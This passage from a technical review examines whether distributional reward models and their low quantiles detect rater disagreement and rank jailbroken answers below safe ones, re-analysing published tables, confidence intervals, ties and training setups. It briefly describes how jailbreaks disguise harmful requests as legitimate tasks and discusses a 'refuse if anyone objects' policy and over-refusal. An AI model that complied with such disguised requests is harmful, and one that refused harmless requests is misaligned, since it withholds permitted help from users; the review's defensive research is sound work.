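Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the mean-and-variance model. They trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured how often each model agreed with an annotator's pick, and they also measured AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUROC here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair with strongly diverging preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed.

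| Reward model | Picks, MultiPref | Disagreement, MultiPref | Picks, HelpSteer2 | Disagreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on all ratings | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained as in the 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

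For single-score models, Zhang and colleagues used a small gap between two scores as a sign of disagreement, but this identified real disagreement slightly worse than guessing. Training a model to predict a mean and a variance by the 2023 method did only a little better than guessing, and the model was much worse at predicting which answer people picked. Zhang and colleagues trained these models themselves on different data, so the original models may have been better. However, the first jailbreak results with low quantiles relied on the 2023 method, which was poor at identifying answers that divide people in this test.

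The new training method uses more of the data by keeping ties and distinguishing slight from strong preferences. It also allows a judge's scores for two similar responses to be correlated instead of assuming they are independent. The model that best detected disagreement was trained on scores for individual responses, which most preference datasets lack.

Wang and colleagues compared whole predicted distributions with the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, probability has to move along the rating scale to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points for their diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model also had a smaller distance than the baseline, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures.

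They also counted how often the model predicted a distribution of ratings with separate peaks. It did so for 63% of responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings lay within a point of each other. The difference is in the right direction, but 38% is a high rate of predicted disagreement for responses that people mostly agreed about. However, a few ratings per response can miss real disagreement.

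Models trained on other kinds of ratings have similar trouble. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), predicted and actual variance had a rank correlation of about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. Predictions clustered in the middle, and the models did not distinguish well between moderate and high disagreement. Without that distinction, a low quantile can't reliably rank a mildly disputed answer above a strongly disputed one. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) used 9,553 comments, each with five labels for the severity of cyberbullying. A model trained on the full set of labels could reproduce the shape of a split vote, while a simpler baseline put nearly everything on one level. But the error rate was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones.

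Adding a variance doesn't reliably improve predictions of which response wins a comparison either. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and measured the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The mean-and-variance model scored better than Bradley-Terry on one benchmark (0.201 versus 0.209) and worse on another (0.242 versus 0.236).

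### Nobody has checked the lower tail

A reward model could predict the amount of disagreement correctly and still get the low end wrong. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives an illustration. If a share $p$ of people apply a label such as "unsafe", the variance of their labels is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 whether 20% or 80% of people apply it. A model that mixed up these two cases would still predict the variance correctly.

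There appears to be no published test of whether a reward model's low quantiles match the harshest human ratings. Several recent papers test something nearby:

- *RewardUQ* checks lower bounds on the probability that one response beats another, and finds errors below 0.01. But these bounds concern reward-model uncertainty, not spread over judgments. The measure also penalizes only bounds that are too high, so a lower bound of zero for every pair would get a perfect score.
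- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves a guarantee about how often its prediction intervals contain the reward. An interval can contain 90% of rewards even if every miss is on the low side. To extend the guarantee to individual responses, the proof assumes a distribution with one peak, which rules out two opposed camps of judges.
- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 5.2%, against 26.7% for its baseline. It compares predictions with a single verified label for each answer (bad, normal or good), so disagreement plays no part.
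- *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) does predict quantiles, but of the chance that a language model will solve a maths problem.

Wang and colleagues say that Dorka's quantile model has unstable tails and that its predicted quantiles can cross, so the 5% quantile may be higher than the 10% one. Their cautious score is the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which on a normal curve is about the 34% quantile, far above the 1% quantile. Using it to choose the most harmless of three answers raised accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 62.8%.

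A basic test would need fairly few ratings per response, because it can pool ratings across responses. If the predicted 1% points are right, about 1% of all human ratings should fall below them. HelpSteer2 has at least 72,000 ratings of individual responses, so roughly 720 should fall below. But its five-step scale is too coarse for this test, since no rating can fall below 1. The test would also require mapping scores learned only from comparisons onto the rating scale. The total could look right even if the predicted points were too low for long answers and too high for dangerous ones, so the test would have to count ratings for harmful requests separately.

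### Whose judgment a very low quantile follows

With 104 ratings of one reply, as in the smaller DICES set, the 0.01-quantile is the second-harshest rating. If two raters call the reply unsafe, the quantile is "unsafe" even if the other 102 disagree. Those two raters can differ from reply to reply, since one reply may offend a religious rater and another may alarm a nurse.

The expert labels are the best argument for listening to the minority of raters who see harm. In about 105 of the 350 conversations, the expert saw harm but the majority of raters did not. The reverse happened in only about 14. Oesterling and colleagues also found that most demographic groups had rules identifying replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. Training a model only on majority labels would leave out those objections. The researchers suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented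 groups to the majority's, so that an objection from any of these groups counts. This resembles using a low quantile, except that a quantile also counts stray objections that don't follow a pattern shared within a group.

It makes sense to act on a warning from a few people when complying could get someone hurt and refusing would only waste a user's time. Zhang and colleagues treat "refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe" as a reasonable policy that common evaluations unfairly penalize. In the 21 WildBench cases where one response complied and the other refused, the benchmark's AI judge always preferred the compliant one.

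The objection is that two raters out of 104 can then make the 0.01-quantile "unsafe" on their own. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their original raters for poor work. If raters like that stayed in the data and erred on the harsh side, they alone could determine every quantile up to about 0.15. The raters who blamed the chatbot for the user's words could also make the 0.01-quantile "unsafe", as could those who disliked the friendly reply about Mount Everest. Since a third of all ratings were "unsafe", almost every conversation probably had at least two objectors, including the many that experts considered benign. The 0.01-quantile would then be "unsafe" for almost every conversation and would hardly distinguish one reply from another. A policy trained on it might also refuse harmless requests, which over-refusal benchmarks measure.

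Using expert raters does not necessarily eliminate disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI answers about mental health were appropriate. They disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks, so more careful rating would not have resolved their differences.

The DICES figures support giving dissenters more weight than a majority vote does, but they don't justify using a quantile as low as 1%. The expert overruled the majority in 30% of conversations, but that figure pools all the cases the majority called safe, whether two raters objected or fifty. With 104 raters, objections would lower the 0.20-quantile only if at least 21 raters objected. This threshold would filter out a few careless raters, but it would also exclude a nurse who was the only one to notice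 a dangerous dose.

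## Ranking tests on safe and jailbroken responses

The main evidence linking low quantiles to jailbreaks comes from ranking existing answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues took 187 pairs of other chatbots' answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one jailbroken, and counted how often a reward model scored the jailbroken answer higher. An ordinary reward model did so for 25.1% of the pairs, and their best distributional reward model, scored by its 0.01-quantile, did so for 13.4%. They didn't train a chatbot on any of these reward models, so the figures don't show how one trained on the low quantile would behave.

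### Hiding the criterion

The experiment needed data from which a reward model can't infer which criterion the judge applied. Half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF are about helpfulness and half are about harmlessness, but the two halves also contain different prompts. Most prompts in the helpfulness half are ordinary requests, whereas people wrote most of those in the harmlessness half to provoke bad behaviour. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels, the models could therefore infer the criterion from the prompt, and they ranked answers to harmful requests by harmlessness and answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness.

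To study hidden context, the researchers had to remove the clue, so they had GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model, relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. For helpfulness, they asked GPT-3.5 which response was more helpful and honest. For harmlessness, they asked which was more harmful and then reversed the answer. When GPT-3.5 labelled comparisons by their original criterion, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their annotators.

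The 25.1% baseline therefore belongs to a reward model trained on deliberately conflicting labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give no jailbreak rate for a model trained on the original labels. That rate might well be lower, because the model would score responses to recognizably harmful requests by harmlessness. But jailbreak prompts often disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, and the model might treat it as one. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much a developer using HH-RLHF as published would gain from the low quantile.

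Relabelling also left most harmful requests with harmlessness labels from people and helpfulness labels from GPT-3.5, and most ordinary requests with the reverse. A wide predicted spread for a jailbroken answer may therefore reflect differences between human and machine labels as well as the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The reward models and the 187 pairs

All the reward models started from LLaMA-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta. For each set of labels (helpfulness, harmlessness, and both combined), Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard, a mean-and-variance and a categorical version. Models trained on one kind of label went through their data twice, and those trained on both went through it once, so that all received roughly the same number of updates.

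The jailbreak prompts came from a 2023 study by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, who collected answers from ChatGPT and Claude and labelled each as good or bad behaviour. Many such jailbreaks present a harmful request as a legitimate task, so that being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the 187 prompts on which one chatbot behaved well and the other badly.

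This selection drops every jailbreak that worked on both chatbots, which are presumably the most effective ones. It also means that the two answers in each pair come from different chatbots. If most of the safe answers came from the same chatbot, a reward model's bias toward that chatbot's style would affect the jailbreak rate for reasons unrelated to harm.

The researchers also measured *helpfulness accuracy* to check whether a reward model that gives jailbroken answers lower scores still gives good answers higher ones. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of HH-RLHF's helpfulness test pairs in which the reward model scores the response that human annotators chose higher than the other response. Random guessing would give 50%.

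| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbroken answer first | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 98 | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 7 | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 57 | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01-quantile | both | 20.3% | 38 | 66.4% |
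| Categorical, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01-quantile | both | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |

The harmlessness-only model almost never ranked the jailbroken answer first, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The helpfulness-only model ranked the jailbroken answer first in 98 of 187 cases (52.4%), which Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute to jailbroken answers generally being more helpful than refusals. The figure is weak support for this, since it is close to chance (the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 60%). If helpfulness labels strongly favoured jailbroken answers, the rate should be far above half. It may be lower because most of the helpfulness labels on harmful requests came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests.

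Switching from the mean to the 0.01-quantile lowered the jailbreak rate of both distributional models. Helpfulness accuracy fell by two points for the mean-and-variance model and did not change for the categorical model. After the switch, both models' helpfulness accuracy was about two points below the standard model's.

### How much is chance, and how much is the baseline

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. With the low quantile, the categorical model ranked 35 fewer jailbroken answers first than it did with its own mean, but only 22 fewer than the standard model did. For the mean-and-variance model, the gain was 19 pairs over its own mean and nine over the standard model. Part of each gain only makes up for worse results with the mean, which led the categorical model to rank 60 jailbroken answers first and the mean-and-variance model 57, compared with 47 for the standard model.

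Comparing the low quantile with the same model's mean isolates the effect of using the quantile, because the network and its training are the same. The comparison with a standard reward model would matter more to a developer deciding whether to replace one.

With only 187 pairs, chance matters as well. If two models rank the jailbroken answer first in shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ pairs, a rough 95% interval for the difference is

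$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

| Comparison | Jailbroken answers ranked first | Fall in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical: mean to 0.01-quantile | 60 to 25 | 18.7 | 10 to 27 |
| Standard to categorical 0.01-quantile | 47 to 25 | 11.8 | 4 to 20 |
| Mean and variance: mean to 0.01-quantile | 57 to 38 | 10.2 | 1 to 19 |
| Standard to mean-and-variance 0.01-quantile | 47 to 38 | 4.8 | −4 to 13 |

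The mean-and-variance model's advantage over the standard model could be due to chance, but the categorical model's advantage probably isn't. When ranked by the mean, the distributional models did worse than the standard model, but by only 10 and 13 pairs, so chance could explain those gaps too.

The formula assumes separate sets of pairs for the two models, but the researchers tested both on the same 187 pairs. A paired calculation requires the number of pairs on which the models disagreed, and Siththaranjan and colleagues report only totals. For the fall from 47 to 25, those totals imply that at least 22 pairs changed sides, and at most 72. The interval is about 7 to 16 percentage points if 22 pairs changed and 3 to 20 if 72 did, so it stays above zero either way. For the fall from 47 to 38, an exact paired test would reach the usual 5% threshold only if 17 or fewer pairs changed sides,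 for example 13 toward the safe answer and four away from it.

Other uncertainty is harder to quantify. Jailbreak writers can reuse the stop-sign prompt's encyclopedia-article wrapper for many other harmful requests. If requests or wrappers recur across the 187 prompts, the pairs are not independent and contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. If they contain less information than about 85 independent pairs, the interval for the categorical model's advantage over the standard model would include zero. The table also gives only one figure per model. Repeating the training with a different random start, or relabelling a different random half of the data, might change any of these figures by several pairs.

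### Ties among ten possible scores

The categorical model gave the best result, but its low quantile can easily produce ties, because every answer with at least 1% probability on the bottom score gets zero.

Siththaranjan and colleagues define the jailbreak rate as the share of prompts for which the jailbroken answer gets the *higher* score. Read literally, this counts a tie as if the safe answer had scored higher, so frequent ties would make the 13.4% rate look better than it is. The researchers' bonus for spreading probability over all ten scores makes ties at zero more likely, because it rewards putting some probability on the lowest score.

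The paper doesn't describe how ties were treated, or whether scores were interpolated to avoid them. Helpfulness accuracy is an indirect check. By the same literal reading, a tie on the helpfulness test is a mistake, because the response that annotators chose has to score higher. Frequent ties should therefore have lowered the categorical model's accuracy when the scoring switched from the mean to the quantile, yet accuracy stayed at 66.2%. If 10% of the helpfulness pairs had tied, the model would have needed 73.6% accuracy on the rest, which is higher than the 72.6% that the helpfulness-only model, the best on this test, achieved overall.

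So ties were probably rare on the helpfulness test, unless the code resolved them in some other way. They could still have been common on jailbreak prompts, where the model may put at least 1% probability on the bottom score for both the refusal and the harmful answer. Counting the tied pairs would show whether they were. The mean-and-variance model almost never produces ties because its quantile varies continuously, and its gain from ranking by the quantile instead of the mean was only about half as large.

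### Detecting that the labels conflict

Siththaranjan and colleagues had another use for the distributional models, which was to detect hidden context. For this they used an explained-variance measure:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}.$$

The numerator of $r^2$ is how much the mean score varies between responses. The denominator is that amount plus the average spread of scores within a response. If judges never disagreed, $r^2$ would be 1, and it falls as more of the variation comes from hidden context.

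They first tried the method on a toy problem with a known answer. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. All judges value options below 0.8 at $a$, but from 0.8 upward, half value the option at $2a$ and the other half at zero. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread only where judges disagree. The option with the highest mean value is 1, while a cautious choice based on the 0.01-quantile would be just below 0.8.

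On the chatbot data, $r^2$ was lowest when the training labels mixed the two criteria.

| Training labels | Mean and variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The drop appeared in both kinds of model, although neither was given any indication that there were two criteria. The values themselves are less informative than the drop, because on the same helpfulness labels the estimated share of variation due to hidden context is 11% with one model and 37% with the other. The bonus for spreading probability probably explains some of this gap, since it widens the categorical model's predictions whether or not people disagree.

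The jailbreak test shows that the extra spread was uneven and often wider for the jailbroken answer, which a low $r^2$ alone can't show. If training on both kinds of label had widened every response's distribution equally, $r^2$ would have fallen just as much, but the low quantile would have ranked the answers in the same order as the mean. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the method's developers presents the jailbreak result as one application and calls detecting hidden context "kind of the main utility" of the method.

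### A different method on the same pairs

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reused the jailbreak test to evaluate a method called Pareto Optimal Preference Learning. The method builds a collection of reward models, each meant to reflect the views of some group of judges, instead of predicting a distribution for each response. A low percentile of the models' scores serves as the low quantile.

The training procedure starts from the 2023 team's own LLaMA-2-7B reward model and changes only its last layer. It begins with 1,000 random candidates for that layer. To select one, it puts the recorded picks in random order, discards every candidate that gets the first pick wrong, and does the same with each following pick until one candidate is left. If all the remaining candidates get a pick wrong, the procedure skips that pick, since it probably conflicts with an earlier one. Different random orders favour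 different groups of judges, so repeating the selection produces a varied new population. The procedure then adds random noise to these candidates and starts again, for 100 generations.

The researchers drew 100 reward models at random from the last generation. They subtracted each model's median score on the training data to make the scores comparable. They then ranked the answers by either the mean or the 10th percentile of the 100 scores.

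For comparison, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation was run on the same last layer. It samples reward models in proportion to how well they fit the picks under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Method and ranking rule | Jailbroken answer first | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, mean | 28.3% | 53 | 67.5% |
| Bayesian, 10th percentile | 27.8% | 52 | 50.4% |
| Pareto Optimal, mean | 17.6% | 33 | 66.1% |
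| Pareto Optimal, 10th percentile | 15.0% | 28 | 65.7% |

The number of misranked pairs fell from 47 with the standard model to 33 with the Pareto method's mean, and to 28 with its 10th percentile. Even if the last drop came from just five changes, all toward the safe answer, an exact paired test would give about a 6% probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from how Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose the reward models, not from using the low end of those models' scores.

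This differs from the categorical model's result, which came entirely from the low quantile, but the two were close, at 28 and 25 pairs. The Pareto method has the practical advantage of taking less than an hour on a single graphics processor, because it leaves most of the network unchanged.

Oddly, the Bayesian method's 10th percentile changed the jailbreak count by only one pair but reduced helpfulness accuracy to chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry formula, which they say handles conflicting preferences poorly. When they ran a version of the toy problem, the Bayesian samples found only one of the two camps, while the Pareto method found both.

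That can't be the whole explanation. If all the sampled reward models had ranked the answers alike, their 10th percentile would have given the same ranking as their mean, and helpfulness accuracy would have stayed near 67.5%. The samples must have differed considerably, but in ways mostly unrelated to helpfulness or harm.

Both the spread of Bayesian samples and the lower confidence bounds in *RewardUQ* reflect the reward model's uncertainty. One failed attempt doesn't rule out such bounds as a defence against jailbreaks, but it is a reason not to assume that every cautious score will work as the 0.01-quantile did for the categorical model.

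The Pareto experiment uses the same starting reward model and the same pairs as the 2023 experiment, and its figures for the older methods match the 2023 table to the decimal, so it is not an independent replication. It also tests a different quantile. A 1st percentile over 100 reward models would depend on just one or two of them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained policies for a grid world and simulated robots, but in the chatbot experiment they only ranked answers.

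### Refusals may win for another reason

In the stop-sign example, the safe answer is a refusal that begins with an apology. If most of the 187 safe answers are like it, a reward model could do well on the test by favouring refusals, even if it has learned nothing about harm.

A low quantile could rank refusals above jailbroken answers even if nobody had labelled any answers for harmlessness. Refusals are short and much alike, so a reward model may predict a narrow spread for them because they contain little to dispute. Jailbroken answers tend to be longer and more detailed, which gives judges more to disagree about. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the human ratings that Zhang and colleagues examined.

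The helpfulness test would not reveal over-refusal, because it consists mostly of ordinary requests with two attempted answers and seldom includes a refusal. A reward model could score a refusal above a good answer to a harmless question and still keep its 66.2% accuracy. A fairer test would pair refusals with good answers to harmless requests, especially requests that sound dangerous but aren't. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not run such a test, so their finding that the low quantile does little damage on harmless prompts does not cover over-refusal.

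Applying the 0.01-quantile to a distributional model trained only on helpfulness labels would also be a simple control for the effect of length and style. If that model's jailbreak rate fell sharply too, disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness couldn't be the main cause of the drop. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models to measure $r^2$, but report low-quantile jailbreak rates only for the models trained on both kinds of label.

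### From a ranking to a trained policy

A policy that reaches the exact optimum of the training objective may not favour the answer that its reward model ranks first, because the optimal policy also depends on the size of the score gap and on how likely the starting model was to give each answer.

Suppose that, on some jailbreak prompt, the starting model is four times as likely to comply as to refuse, and the reward model scores the refusal one point higher. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's odds of complying are $4e^{-1} \approx 1.5$ to 1. The pair counts as a success in the ranking test, but the policy still complies more often than it refuses. The refusal would have to score more than $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ points higher for the policy to refuse more often. If the starting model is instead four times as likely to refuse, and the reward model wrongly scores the jailbroken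 answer one point higher, the odds of complying are about 0.7 to 1. The policy would then mostly refuse, even though the pair counts as a failure.

A weaker drift penalty makes the ranking matter more, since halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the gap. It also gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the reward model. The 13.4% jailbreak rate doesn't measure the sizes of the gaps, so one can't infer from it how often a trained policy would comply.

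Reward models also have an easier task than policies. A reward model sees the finished answer, so it can recognize an article about cutting down stop signs however the user asked for it. A policy has to decide from the prompt whether to start writing. Its training may not include prompts like the ones in the test, in which case its resistance depends on how well it generalizes from other harmful requests. A better reward model can't train the policy on prompts that aren't in the training set.

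The ranking test also covers only one family of attacks. Siththaranjan and colleagues say their approach can detect jailbreaks that set helpfulness against harmlessness. If a jailbreak instead hides the harm from annotators, the low quantile won't reflect it, as with the dangerous drug dose that no judge noticed.

### No tests yet with newer models or other quantiles

No one appears to have independently replicated the 2023 experiment. Only Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues have published work that reuses its jailbreak test. Later research with the same kinds of reward model has studied other questions. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested mean-and-variance models on human disagreement, not on jailbreak pairs.

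*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used the 2023 method as a baseline for learning individual users' tastes. The released code trains both the mean-and-variance and the categorical model on new preference data, but it measures only accuracy. The paper also tested the 2023 method on a toy problem with four groups of annotators, where it captured how uncertain the scores were but couldn't accurately separate the groups. This could matter for a low quantile, which should reflect the unhappiest group's scores, because two sets of groups can have the same overall spread but very different worst scores.

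*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) used five reward models from a public leaderboard to score five ways of responding to a query, including refusals. Two of these were newer quantile models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B and QRM-Gemma-2-27B. But the study used ordinary numerical scores to test how well reward models' preferences match those of users, and did not compare a low quantile with the mean.

Results for other quantiles would be the easiest to get. Siththaranjan and colleagues report only the 0.01-quantile and don't explain why they chose it. Their models already predict a whole distribution for each of the 374 answers, so computing the jailbreak rate at the 0.05-, 0.10- or 0.20-quantile would require no further training. If the gain appeared only at 0.01, it would depend on the part of the distribution that the data constrain least. It would be more convincing if the jailbreak rate fell steadily as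 the quantile was lowered from the median, and developers could then choose a quantile that a few careless judges can't determine.

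## Language models trained on the low end of predicted scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues used low quantiles only to rank existing answers. Dorka trained a language model on a distributional reward model's cautious score. The reward model then predicted better low quantiles for the trained model's answers, but Dorka didn't test whether fewer of them were harmful. Other researchers have trained language models on the worst of several criteria, or on the lowest score from several reward models, also without measuring harm separately. No published study appears to have trained a language model on a low quantile of a distributional reward model and had an independent judge count the harmful answers. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use disagreement between judgments to choose among candidate answers, without training the language model.

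### A distribution built from 19 attributes

Dorka's reward model adds two parts on top of an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 network that was already an ordinary reward model. Training leaves the original network unchanged.

One part predicts 19 attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style, from labels scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each attribute has 19 small linear models, one for each quantile from 5% to 95%. For a label $l$ and a prediction $q$, the loss at quantile $\tau$ is

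$$\rho_\tau(l,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(l-q) & \text{if } l \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-l) & \text{if } l < q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.05$, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore the value that 5% of labels fall below.

The other part, a gating network, takes only the prompt as input and gives each attribute a weight. It is trained on preference pairs so that the weighted average score predicts which response was preferred. It can give more weight to code style for a programming question and to safety for a harmful request. Only one of the 19 attributes is specifically about safety. That attribute is a label from the BeaverTails dataset for whether a response is safe, and Dorka doesn't report how much weight it gets.

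The predicted spread also probably doesn't measure how much people's judgments of the same response vary. Dorka leaves training on people's conflicting labels for the same response to future work. The linear models instead learn how labels vary among responses with similar features. If the features don't distinguish right from wrong answers to a maths problem, the model will predict a wide spread for both, even if every judge would agree about each answer.

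### Better predicted quantiles, but no count of bad answers

The policy was another eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. Dorka fine-tuned it on the responses annotators chose in HH-RLHF, then ran reinforcement learning on prompts from the same dataset. Dorka trained one version on exponential utility, calculated by applying $-e^{-\lambda r}$ to each predicted quantile and averaging the results. The baseline trained on the mean of the same predicted distribution.

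By the end of training, the cautious policy had higher predicted scores than the baseline at all five quantiles that Dorka plotted, from 5% to 25%. The two policies had about the same average score under the reward model, so the cautious policy's scores at higher quantiles must have been lower. It had apparently moved toward answers with a narrower predicted spread.

Dorka concludes that the policy produces fewer extremely negative responses, but doesn't report how many there were. The plotted values are averages over many responses. If 99 responses improve slightly and one stays extremely negative, the average low quantile rises even though the number of extremely negative responses hasn't changed. No person or independent model judged the policy's responses.

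The only safety result in the paper is for the reward model. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank the better of two responses first, Dorka's model scored 91.1%. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 92.2%. Dorka ranked the responses by their mean scores, so this result doesn't test the cautious score.

Dorka also does not report the value of $\lambda$, which matters a great deal when labels run from 0 to 1. If two answers have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, their guaranteed scores with $\lambda = 1$ are 0.595 and 0.555, so the more uncertain answer is barely penalized. With $\lambda = 10$, they are 0.55 and 0.15.

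The gain may have another explanation. Dorka used the utility itself as the reward, without converting it back to a score, which also penalizes variation in score between the policy's own outputs. Suppose there is no disagreement about any answer. A policy that alternates between answers worth 0.2 and 0.8 has the same average score as one whose answers are always worth 0.5. But with $\lambda = 5$, its average utility is −0.19, compared with −0.08 for the steady policy. Putting an ordinary reward model's score through the same formula would also have this effect. A baseline trained on $-e^{-\lambda\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the predicted mean, would show how much the predicted distribution adds.

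### Averaging the quantiles hides the conflict

Dorka describes the final distribution as a mixture of the attribute distributions, but the formula averages their quantiles:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(\tau),$$

where $g_m$ is the weight of attribute $m$. A true mixture would instead average the cumulative distribution functions, $F(r) = \sum_m g_m F_m(r)$, and read the quantiles off the result.

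The difference is easiest to see with two equally weighted attributes and no uncertainty about either. The answers below are those from the earlier tie, plus one that gives safe partial help.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Every quantile after averaging | Lower half of a true mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Refusal | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Safe partial help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

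With averaging, the harmful answer gets 0 at every quantile, so it ties with safe partial help however low a quantile the training uses. A true mixture keeps the −1, so a low quantile favours safe partial help, but it still doesn't separate the harmful answer from the refusal.

In general, the variance of a true mixture is

$$\sum_m g_m \sigma_m^2 + \sum_m g_m (\mu_m - \mu)^2,$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation for attribute $m$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The right-hand sum is the conflict between attributes. Averaging quantiles removes it and leaves only the spread within each attribute.

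This undermines the safety argument, which relies on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to widen the distribution of predicted scores for a jailbroken answer. Disagreement about whether an answer is harmful can still lower its low quantiles. But if everyone agrees that it is harmful, the mean and every quantile fall by the same amount, so the penalty is the same as in an ordinary reward model.

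The gating network can compensate by giving harmlessness more weight. If that weight is $g$, the harmful answer in the table scores $1-2g$ and the refusal scores $2g-1$. On an openly harmful request, $g$ might be 0.9, so the refusal scores much higher. But the gating network sets $g$ without using the answer, so a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as an ordinary one can keep $g$ low. If $g$ is 0.3, the harmful answer scores +0.4 at every quantile and beats safe partial help. In a true mixture, the harmful answer's 5% quantile would still be −1, because harmlessness has more than 5% of the weight.

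Averaging makes sense if all judges weigh helpfulness and harmlessness the same way, since each would then give the harmful answer a 0. It doesn't suit the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, where some judges consider only helpfulness and others only harmlessness.

The remedy is simple. Exponential utility for a true mixture is the weighted average of each attribute's utility,

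$$\sum_m g_m\, \mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda R_m}\big],$$

which the existing reward model could already supply. With $\lambda = 2$ and equal weights, the harmful answer's guaranteed score would fall from 0 to −0.66. This change would require retraining the policy but not the reward model.

### Taking the worst of several criteria

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, keeps the criteria separate until the last step. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses to HH-RLHF prompts on one principle at a time, such as toxicity, factuality or conciseness. Each principle got its own preference model, and a fixed rule combined their scores into a reward. The rules included:

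- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preferences;
- the lowest score, or a softened version of it;
- the average minus a multiple of the variance between principles;
- the score at the one-third quantile of the 12 principles.

The last rule trains a policy on a low quantile of several judgments of each response, though the quantile is much less extreme than 1%. Williams compared the rules by training GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, and using GPT-4-Turbo to judge which of two policies' responses was better. Every rule clearly beat training on a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were no larger than noise, so the gain came from splitting the judgment into principles rather than from caution about the lowest-scoring one.

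Williams reports no separate harmlessness results. GPT-4-Turbo gave one overall verdict on each pair, so a rule that reduced toxicity but made answers less useful could have shown no overall gain. Human evaluators strongly preferred a Llama-2-7B model trained on the weighted sum to one trained on a single preference model, but they didn't compare the weighted sum with the cautious rules. GPT-2-medium is also poorly suited to a jailbreak test because it could hardly give competent help with a dangerous task.

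The lowest-score rule has the same scale problem described earlier for the harshest judge. Adding a constant to all of one principle's scores can change which principle is lowest without changing any predicted pick. Williams doesn't discuss how the principles' scales compare.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, put the criteria on a common scale. For each medical question, a policy writes 16 answers, and GPT-4o-mini marks each answer as passing or failing on 5 to 17 criteria. The researchers subtract the group's average from each mark and divide by the group's standard deviation, giving a standardized score $Z_j$ for criterion $j$. Training then uses a soft minimum of the $M$ scores:

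$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\Big).$$

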